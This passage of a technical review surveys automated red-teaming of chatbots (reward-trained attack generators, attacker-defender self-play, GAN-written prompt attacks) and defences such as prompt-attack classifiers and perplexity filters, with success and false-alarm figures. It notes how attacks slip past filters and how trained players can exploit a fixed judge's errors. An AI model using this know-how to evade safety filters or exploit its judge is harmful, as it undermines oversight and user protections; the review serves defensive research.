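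Hong and colleagues used a GPT-2 with 137 million parameters as the generator. When the target was another GPT-2, the novelty rewards made the messages more varied but left the share of toxic replies about the same. Against two models trained to follow instructions, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, the rewards increased both the variety of messages and the share of toxic replies. The randomness term alone increased diversity only a little. The evaluation somewhat favours the method because it measured diversity with self-BLEU and sentence vectors, which the novelty rewards also use.

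The generator also found 196 messages that drew supposedly toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with extensive safety training. But the printed examples look harmless. In one, the chatbot politely explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gives it a 94 per cent probability of being toxic. The generator seems to have found errors in the classifier as well as, or instead of, weaknesses in the chatbot.

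Lee and colleagues' results support this suspicion. They tested the same kind of novelty training against Llama-2-7b-chat, with Llama-Guard as the classifier, and it produced no successful messages. Different settings may also have contributed, since Hong and colleagues say the weights of the novelty rewards can depend on the model and task.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues instead trained the generator to write each message with a probability proportional to its reward. They used a method called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. The reward combines the classifier's probability of harm, $p_{\text{harm}}$, with how natural the message is to the pretrained model:

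$$R(x) = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_y[\log p_{\text{harm}}(x, y)]\right) \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each part. This is close to the optimum of the penalised objective above, so the new element is mainly the way of reaching it. Training minimises

$$L(x) = \left(\log \frac{Z\, \pi(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2$$

where $Z$ is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every message only if $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z$.

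Suppose there are only two messages, with rewards of 3 and 1. The correct probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and $Z$ is 4. If the generator has nearly collapsed and gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the loss is 0.08 for the first message and 10.4 for the second. The second message therefore produces a much larger correction, but only if it is included in training. The method ensures that it is by storing earlier messages and training on them again, which plain REINFORCE doesn't do.

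The GFlowNet alone did poorly against models with safety training, where few messages earn a high reward. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which they collected the successful messages from the first stage and trained the original pretrained model on them with ordinary MLE. This raised the success rate against Gemma-2b-it from 12 to 85 per cent. Like the Mosscap GANs, the final generator imitates its training messages, but those messages were all successful attacks.

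The two-stage method succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 81 per cent of the time with GPT-2 as the generator and 93 per cent with the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The two generators' messages were about equally diverse, with an average cosine distance of 0.83 in both cases (identical messages have a distance of zero). A generator trained against Llama-2-7b-chat also succeeded against GPT-4o with 65 per cent of its messages. This figure is not comparable with the 18 per cent that Llama 3.2 achieved on Mosscap, where the aim was to extract a password.

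### Keeping the best example of each kind

Novelty rewards and cosine distance both measure differences in text, but messages with different text can use the same strategy. Wang and colleagues defined variety by a message's purpose and method, combining 14 categories of harm with 11 styles, such as role play, to get their 154 kinds. An archive keeps the best messages of each kind, so an effective message of one kind can't displace a weaker one of another.

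The generator receives a category $c$ and a style $s$ as instructions, and its reward is

$$r(c, s, x) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x, y)\big]$$

where $r(x, y)$ is Llama-Guard's probability that the exchange is unsafe. The other two factors are probabilities, estimated by language models, that the message belongs to the requested category and style. A message that is very likely to succeed but has only a 10 per cent probability of being in the right style therefore earns little. Wang and colleagues trained four copies of GPT-2, each responsible for different styles, with the GFlowNet method as the underlying algorithm.

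Coverage is the share of the 154 kinds for which a generator wrote at least one message, successful or not. The quality-diversity score is the sum of the harm scores of the best message of each kind, so its maximum is 154.

| Target | Measure | REINFORCE | GFlowNet | Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Score | 64.2 | 80.2 | 102.2 |
| | Coverage | 58% | 74% | 96% |
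| Gemma-2-9B | Score | 63.9 | 77.0 | 93.9 |
| | Coverage | 58% | 75% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Score | 81.2 | 101.3 | 130.2 |
| | Coverage | 68% | 80% | 98% |

Most of the improvement comes from covering more kinds. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the average score per kind covered is about 0.7 for all three methods. This average fell slightly against Gemma-2-9B and rose only against Qwen2.5-7B. None of the figures in the table are attack success rates. A generator that fails nearly every time can still score well if it succeeds once with each kind.

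The ranking stayed the same when Wang and colleagues used a different model to classify the styles. They kept Llama-Guard's harm scores in that check, so errors in those scores could still inflate the results.

### Training the target on the messages

How much these generators improve safety depends on whether their messages help developers fix the target model. Lee and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning six copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse attacks, each on 1,024 messages from a different generator. They then attacked every copy with messages from all six generators.

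Fine-tuning on the two-stage generator's messages reduced that generator's success rate from 85 to less than 4 per cent. It also protected against the other generators, and scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed. After fine-tuning on any of the other sets, the two-stage generator still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. The messages that covered more weaknesses therefore made better training data, although the success rate fell most for messages from the same source as the training set.

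The main experiments of Hong and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues measure only the attacks, so they don't show whether novelty rewards or an archive would help as much with repairs.

### When the target learns too

A target that learns during training makes old attacks less profitable, which might also stop the generator from repeating itself. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and a separate judge model scores the answer. The basic game is

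$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_A,\, y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

where $\pi_A$ is the attacker and $\pi_D$ the defender. A refusal scores zero and a harmful answer scores below zero. Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, the defender is safe against every message. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any message brought the score below zero, the attacker would switch to it, so no such message can exist.

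The proof doesn't show that training reaches equilibrium, and it defines safety by the judge's score. A defender that refuses everything also meets that definition, so Liu and colleagues included harmless requests, which the attacker rewrites to look suspicious, and penalised the defender for refusing them.

Self-play, in which the defender trains alongside the attacker, made the attacks more varied. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of its messages used the same tactic, out of 35 identified. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent of messages.

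Two later studies argue that attacker and defender should be separate models. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two roles pull shared parameters in opposite directions. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is itself unsafe. The table compares results for Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak, a benchmark containing both disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful.

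| Study | Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | None | 86.4% | 99.2% |
| | Self-play with one model | 48.9% | 97.9% |
| Wen and colleagues | None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| | Defender learns, attacker fixed | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| | Both learn | 19.8% | 96.8% |
| Paulus and colleagues | None | 69.6% | 100% |
| | Defender learns, attacker fixed | 16.6% | Not reported in this comparison |
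| | Both learn | 8.5% | 94.4% |

The untrained model's rate differs between studies, at least partly because each used a different judge, so only comparisons within a study are reliable. All three methods made the model much harder to attack. It is less clear whether the attacker has to learn. Paulus and colleagues got a safer defender when the attacker learned. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a fixed attacker led to fewer harmful answers than a learning one, but also to more refusals of harmless requests.

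The defenders still had weaknesses. Wen and colleagues tried ten strategies per harmful request over several turns of conversation, and at least one strategy succeeded for 85 per cent of requests, down from 95 per cent before training. Paulus and colleagues' method reduced the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 99 to 70 per cent.

### How far the GAN analogy goes

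Wen and colleagues' training procedure closely resembles SeqGAN's. The attacker first learns from example attacks by MLE, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to write them. Training then alternates between updating the defender against a fixed attacker and updating the attacker against a fixed defender. In each update, the model being updated writes several texts for the same input, and each text's reward is measured relative to the group's average, a baseline that SeqGAN's update lacks.

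When an attacker and a defender train against each other, one can become too strong for the other to learn from, as in GAN training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) first trains the attacker on a graded curriculum so that the defender doesn't dominate.

But the two games have different goals. At a GAN's ideal equilibrium, the generator matches the real texts. At the safety game's equilibrium, the defender succeeds and the attacker has no effective message left. The attacker has no collection of real attacks to match, so the equilibrium doesn't guarantee varied attacks. Developers also keep the defender after training, whereas the users of a GAN keep the generator.

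The scoring also differs from that of a GAN, where the discriminator is both opponent and judge and learns during training. In these safety games, a separate, fixed model scores the defender's answers, and both players can learn to exploit its errors.

Paulus and colleagues also reject the zero-sum rule of the original GAN game, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss. Under that rule, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker when the defender answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind for the other.

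### Comparison with small GANs

None of the red-teaming studies above used SeqGAN or RelGAN as a baseline. Of the experiments described here, only the Mosscap experiment directly compared text GANs with a pretrained generator on a chatbot. In that experiment, Llama, trained only by imitation, wrote more fluently than either GAN.

Reward training could reduce that fluency advantage. Liu and colleagues report that the base model's perplexity was 8.6 on messages from the attacker trained alone and 24.7 on those from the one trained through self-play. They take the increase as evidence of novelty, but awkward text would also have higher perplexity.

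Pretrained generators need fewer attack examples, though they have already learned from a lot of ordinary text. Lee and colleagues' imitation baseline used 3,003 examples, compared with 52,316 for the Mosscap GANs. Lee and colleagues' stronger generators produced most of their own training data by querying the target. No one has trained a GAN and a pretrained generator on attack collections of different sizes, so the difference in data needs is unmeasured.

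A pretrained generator can also be small. Hong and colleagues used a GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, which take up about 0.27 GB at two bytes each. This weakens the argument that attackers with little hardware need GANs. But training against a target takes a lot of time and memory. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the target, the GFlowNet stage took almost 42 hours and 78 GB of graphics memory, while REINFORCE took more than five days. The MLE stage, which doesn't query the target, took two hours and 37 GB. Wang and colleagues report 48 hours for their method and 112 for GFlowNets and REINFORCE, but they attribute the saving to running several generators in parallel, which shortens the wait without necessarily reducing the total computation. Joint training of attacker and defender can take far more computation. Paulus and colleagues used 16 Nvidia H200 processors for up to 48 hours per run. A GAN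 that only imitates its training data doesn't have to query a target during training.

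## What defenders observe: detection, false alarms and reported use

A chatbot's operator sees a message but not who or what wrote it. A filter can compare the text with known attacks or check whether it reads like normal language. Both checks should easily catch GAN-written attacks, because these imitate known attacks and often garble them. It is harder to stop them without also blocking harmless messages.

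### How a prompt-attack classifier works

A prompt-attack classifier is a small language model that outputs a score instead of text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for the successor to PromptGuard, describes a typical design. The program splits a message into tokens, up to 512 at a time, and a pretrained network turns them into vectors. The classifier uses these vectors to compute one logit for "benign" and one for "malicious", which softmax converts into probabilities. For example, logits of 0.5 and 2.5 give a probability of 0.88 for "malicious", so the classifier would block the message at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

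The classifier learns to flag attacks from examples of attacks and harmless text. A GAN trained on similar attacks learns to reproduce the features that the classifier flags, so the better it imitates the attacks, the easier its messages should be to detect.

Clumsy wording does little to hide an attack from classifiers, because they often rely on individual words. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) describe a ProtectAI detector that classified a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning as an attack. The detector gave most of its attention to the word "ignore". A garbled attack usually still contains such words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) likewise found that defences react to certain words, topics and positions in the text instead of the sender's intent. Relying on these features helps detectors catch GAN text but also causes false alarms.

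### How a perplexity filter works

A perplexity filter needs no examples of attacks. It uses a language model to compute a message's perplexity, which is higher when the tokens are less predictable, and blocks the message if the perplexity exceeds a threshold. If every token has a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5. Suppose a message of 40 tokens contains five garbled ones in a row, each with a probability of 0.0001. The perplexity of the whole message rises only to 13, because the other 35 tokens are ordinary and keep the average low. A windowed filter computes perplexity over short stretches of the message instead. A window of ten tokens that includes all five garbled ones has a perplexity of about 224.

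Some language filters use a classifier instead of perplexity. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested one such filter, a gibberish detector from the toolkit LLM-Guard.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter did extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text. Nobody measured the perplexity of the SeqGAN and RelGAN messages from the Mosscap experiment. SeqGAN's had poor grammar, so they are probably closer to the unreadable strings. RelGAN's are harder to place because they were nearly as understandable as the human messages.

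Attackers can also optimise for low perplexity. When *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested such attacks, almost all passed a filter that scored the whole message, but only 20 per cent passed one that scored it window by window.

### Whom a language filter would block

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Attacks with LSTM-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* proposes that chatbots' defences also check grammar, spelling and coherence. Rashid and colleagues compare this to email filters, which have long used language errors to spot phishing. They did not build or test such a filter.

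The researchers' own results suggest that filtering messages by grammar, spelling and coherence would stop the wrong ones. Llama's attacks had better grammar and spelling than the human-written attacks, so a filter strict enough to block Llama's would block even more of the human ones. The people who wrote those were trying to extract a password, but harmless users probably don't type any more carefully. Checking coherence would barely distinguish RelGAN's messages from human ones. The filter would work best against SeqGAN, whose messages were already the least effective.

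People who write in a second language would be among the first harmless users blocked. They tend to repeat the same errors, so the filter would block them repeatedly, and rewording a message might not help. None of the studies described here measured how often this would happen.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity and cause many false alarms. A test meant to catch gibberish could therefore flag an error message that a programmer pastes into a chatbot.

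A typing error raises perplexity most in short messages. Suppose that a misspelt word splits into three tokens with a probability of 0.001 each, and that all other tokens have a probability of 0.2. The error raises the perplexity from 5 to 19 in a message of 12 tokens, but only to 6.5 in a message of 60. The 40-token message with five garbled tokens has a perplexity of 13, so any threshold on whole-message perplexity that blocks it would also block the 12-token message with the typing error.

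*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined 21 real texts before and after an attack altered them. The attack raised the average perplexity of only nine, and perplexity varied so much between texts that any threshold would have caused many errors. The study concludes that perplexity could support other defences but is not practical on its own.

### False alarms by PromptGuard and its successors

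PromptGuard flagged about 99 per cent of the GANs' messages in the Mosscap experiment, but Rashid and colleagues did not test it on harmless ones. Li and Liu had already done so. They built a test set called NotInject from words that are common in attacks but rare in ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 339 harmless messages containing one, two or three of these words, and people checked the results. Li and Liu also tested the detectors on other harmless messages and on attacks:

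| Detector | Harmless messages with trigger words flagged | Other harmless messages flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard flagged 336 of the 339 messages. Even without deliberate trigger words, it was only 1.3 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless message. Its high detection rate on the GANs' messages is therefore weak evidence that it could tell them from harmless ones, since it might have flagged almost any request to a chatbot.

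The label "injection" probably explains much of this. The original PromptGuard used it for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally. That definition makes some sense for web pages and emails, where instructions to a model are suspicious, but a user's message to a chatbot is normally an instruction. Rashid and colleagues counted both "injection" and "jailbreak" as detections. Meta dropped the injection label from Prompt Guard 2 because it was too broad to be useful.

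The comparison favours InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own detector. To reduce false alarms, they trained it on 1,000 harmless messages that GPT-4o-mini had written around suspicious words, in much the same way as it had written the test set. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that adding hard harmless examples to a detector's training data almost eliminated false alarms on similar test messages but left most of them on security-related messages from public collections. One of their detectors had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and detection) above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of those public messages. Shire and Kim chose the public messages as a stress test, so the false alarm rate should be lower in normal use.

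*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides a more independent comparison. Liu tested 15 detectors on emails, web pages, software documentation and the outputs of tools that AI agents use. To get harmless tool outputs, he ran the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without inserting any attack. He also counted the tasks affected by false alarms, because a single one can stop an agent's whole task. PIGuard in the table gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input.

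| | PromptGuard | PIGuard | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text flagged | 5.8% | 9.4% | 0.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | 31.9% | 29.5% | 0.6% |
| Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | 53.6% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | 4.8% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% false alarms | 9.5% | 2.1% | 69.4% |

PromptGuard's false-alarm rate of 5.8 per cent on ordinary text is far below the 73 per cent that Li and Liu measured. The type of text probably accounts for most of the difference, because emails and web pages contain fewer direct requests than messages to a chatbot. Formatting can also cause false alarms. PIGuard's rate on software documentation fell from 24.6 to 5.6 per cent when Liu removed the markup. One of the tool outputs that PIGuard flagged with near certainty merely confirmed a password change.

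Prompt Guard 2 is much better than the original Prompt Guard on all five measures, and in *Model Cards & Prompt formats* Meta now advises developers to switch to it. On Meta's private benchmark, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught 97.5 per cent of attacks, compared with 21.2 per cent for the original. Meta credits a change to the training loss that penalises extreme outputs on harmless text. But Meta also expanded the training data, and the model card doesn't separate the two effects.

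The improvement came with a narrower definition of an attack. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, whether or not they are likely to work. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *prompt guard* reports that it caught 97.3 per cent of a set of Gandalf attacks and wrongly flagged 3.2 per cent of NotInject messages. (No whole number of messages out of 339 gives the exact false-alarm rate, so the test must have used a different version of NotInject.) On a collection of injections published by the company Deepset, its F1 score was only 0.24, which means it caught about 13 per cent of the attacks if it raised no false alarms.

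Rashid and colleagues used the original PromptGuard, so their result doesn't show how well Prompt Guard 2 would detect GAN text. Many Mosscap messages use stories or letter puzzles instead of telling the chatbot to ignore its instructions, and GAN imitations of these messages might go undetected.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. As an illustration, suppose that a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are attacks, and that a filter detects 99 per cent of attacks and flags 5 per cent of harmless messages. It then flags 990 attacks and $0.05 \times 999{,}000 = 49{,}950$ harmless messages. The share of flags that are correct is

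$$\frac{990}{990 + 49{,}950} \approx 1.9\%$$

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is realistic. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a rate of 5.7 per cent for a combination of defences tested on harmless retrieved documents. Most of the false alarms occurred because technical documentation and similar texts contained language that resembled instructions.

With the same illustrative traffic and 99 per cent detection, the results at lower false-alarm rates would be:

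| False-alarm rate | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49.8% |

Detectors usually catch fewer attacks when the operator raises the threshold to reduce false alarms. On AgentDojo, Prompt Guard 2 detected 69.4 per cent of attacks at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. At the same rates, in a million messages containing 1,000 attacks, it would flag 694 attacks and 9,990 harmless messages, so 6.5 per cent of its flags would be correct.

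The same arithmetic weakens the case for adding a grammar filter. Suppose the grammar filter also flags 5 per cent of harmless messages, independently of the first filter, and the chatbot blocks anything either one flags. The chatbot then blocks about 97,400 harmless messages instead of 49,950. Because the first filter missed only ten attacks, the grammar filter blocks about 47,500 more harmless messages to catch at most ten more attacks. The grammar filter would be more useful if the first filter missed many attacks and those attacks were badly written.

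The share of flags that are correct depends on how common attacks are. In a game like Gandalf, nearly every message is an attack, so nearly every flag is correct. Attacks are probably much rarer on a bank's customer-service page, where the harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does with flagged messages. A 5 per cent false-alarm rate may be tolerable if the system only logs them, but if it blocks them, nearly 50,000 customers' messages go unanswered.

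### GAN text as training data for detectors

Defenders can also use a text GAN to improve a detector. *Detecting Deceptive Reviews using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Aghakhani, Machiry and colleagues, 2018) describes one such system, FakeGAN. Its generator learns to write deceptive hotel reviews, using rollouts in training as SeqGAN does. It has two discriminators. The main one separates truthful reviews from deceptive and generated ones, and becomes the detector after training. The other separates deceptive reviews written by people from generated ones. The generator's reward is the sum of the two discriminators' scores, so it learns to write reviews that look like deceptive ones but pass as truthful.

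FakeGAN's data set contained 400 truthful reviews from TripAdvisor and 400 deceptive ones by paid writers. The accuracy of its classifier, the main discriminator, had levelled off at about 82 per cent before the adversarial phase, which added generated reviews to the training. Afterwards it reached 89.1 per cent. The best existing classifier, which used no generated text, had already achieved about 89.8 per cent on the same data.

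The gain is also uncertain because the test sets were small. After Aghakhani and colleagues removed the longest reviews, 685 remained, and each of the five test sets contained about 137. They show the accuracy before and after for one of these sets, where about ten more reviews were classified correctly. They also tried several training schedules and describe no separate data for choosing among them, so the final accuracy may be higher than it would be on new reviews.

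The second discriminator eventually recognised generated reviews about 99 per cent of the time. This supports the expectation that GAN text is easy to detect, at least for a classifier trained on the same generator's output. It also shows that generated text can be useful for training even if it is unconvincing.

Generated text can make a detector less accurate if it is mislabelled. In one test, Aghakhani and colleagues used a single discriminator and had the generator imitate truthful reviews, while the discriminator learned to treat all generated text as deceptive. Accuracy fell from 83 to about 65 per cent. A prompt-attack detector could have the same problem. If a GAN garbles an attack into an odd but harmless question, a detector trained to treat that question as an attack learns to flag others like it.

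A later system, spamGAN, also learns from unlabelled reviews. Stanton and Irissappane (2019), in *GANs for Semi-Supervised Opinion Spam Detection*, report that it beat other detectors on TripAdvisor reviews when few labelled ones were available. Some of that advantage may come from the unlabelled real reviews rather than the generated ones. *Leveraging GPT-2 for Classifying Spam Reviews with Limited Labeled Data* (2020) presents a version built on GPT-2 as more accurate on longer reviews.

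Rashid and colleagues did not train a detector on their GANs' messages, so the Mosscap experiment does not show whether such training would bring a comparable gain against prompt attacks. The closest evidence comes from InjecGuard, for which GPT-4o-mini wrote 435 extra training examples in formats such as emails and tables. With these examples, detection rose from 70.2 to 76.0 per cent, and false alarms on ordinary harmless messages fell from 21.5 to 18.6 per cent. But false alarms on NotInject rose from 24.8 to 35.7 per cent. They fell to 12.7 per cent only after Li and Liu added the 1,000 harmless examples and retrained the detector from scratch.

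Further training can also damage a detector that already works well. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 to catch trigger-based injections. Over three epochs, the detector's false alarm rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from zero to 47 per cent. Anyone who adds GAN-written attacks to a training set would therefore need to measure false alarms on unrelated text as well as the detection rate.

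GAN messages are unlikely to be the most useful additions to a detector's training data. A detector learns little from attacks that it already flags with confidence, and PromptGuard flagged nearly all of the GANs' messages. Someone would still have to check which of the missed messages work as attacks before labelling them.

### Evidence of real use

None of the studies described here documents anyone using a text GAN to attack a chatbot outside an experiment. Rashid and colleagues warn that attackers may do so but give no example.

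Threat reports from companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic could provide direct evidence that attackers use GANs if investigators found a GAN's code, training files or an offer to sell one. A report that doesn't mention GANs is much weaker evidence that nobody uses them, because an attacker can train a small GAN on a private computer, without an account that an AI company could monitor. The target's operator receives only the finished messages.

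Defenders can rarely tell from those messages what produced them. FakeGAN's second discriminator could recognise generated reviews because it had trained on output from the same generator, but a chatbot's operator would not have the attacker's generator output to train on. An ungrammatical attack might come from a GAN, a hurried person or someone writing in a second language. Even a large increase in such messages would not by itself show that attackers had started using GANs.
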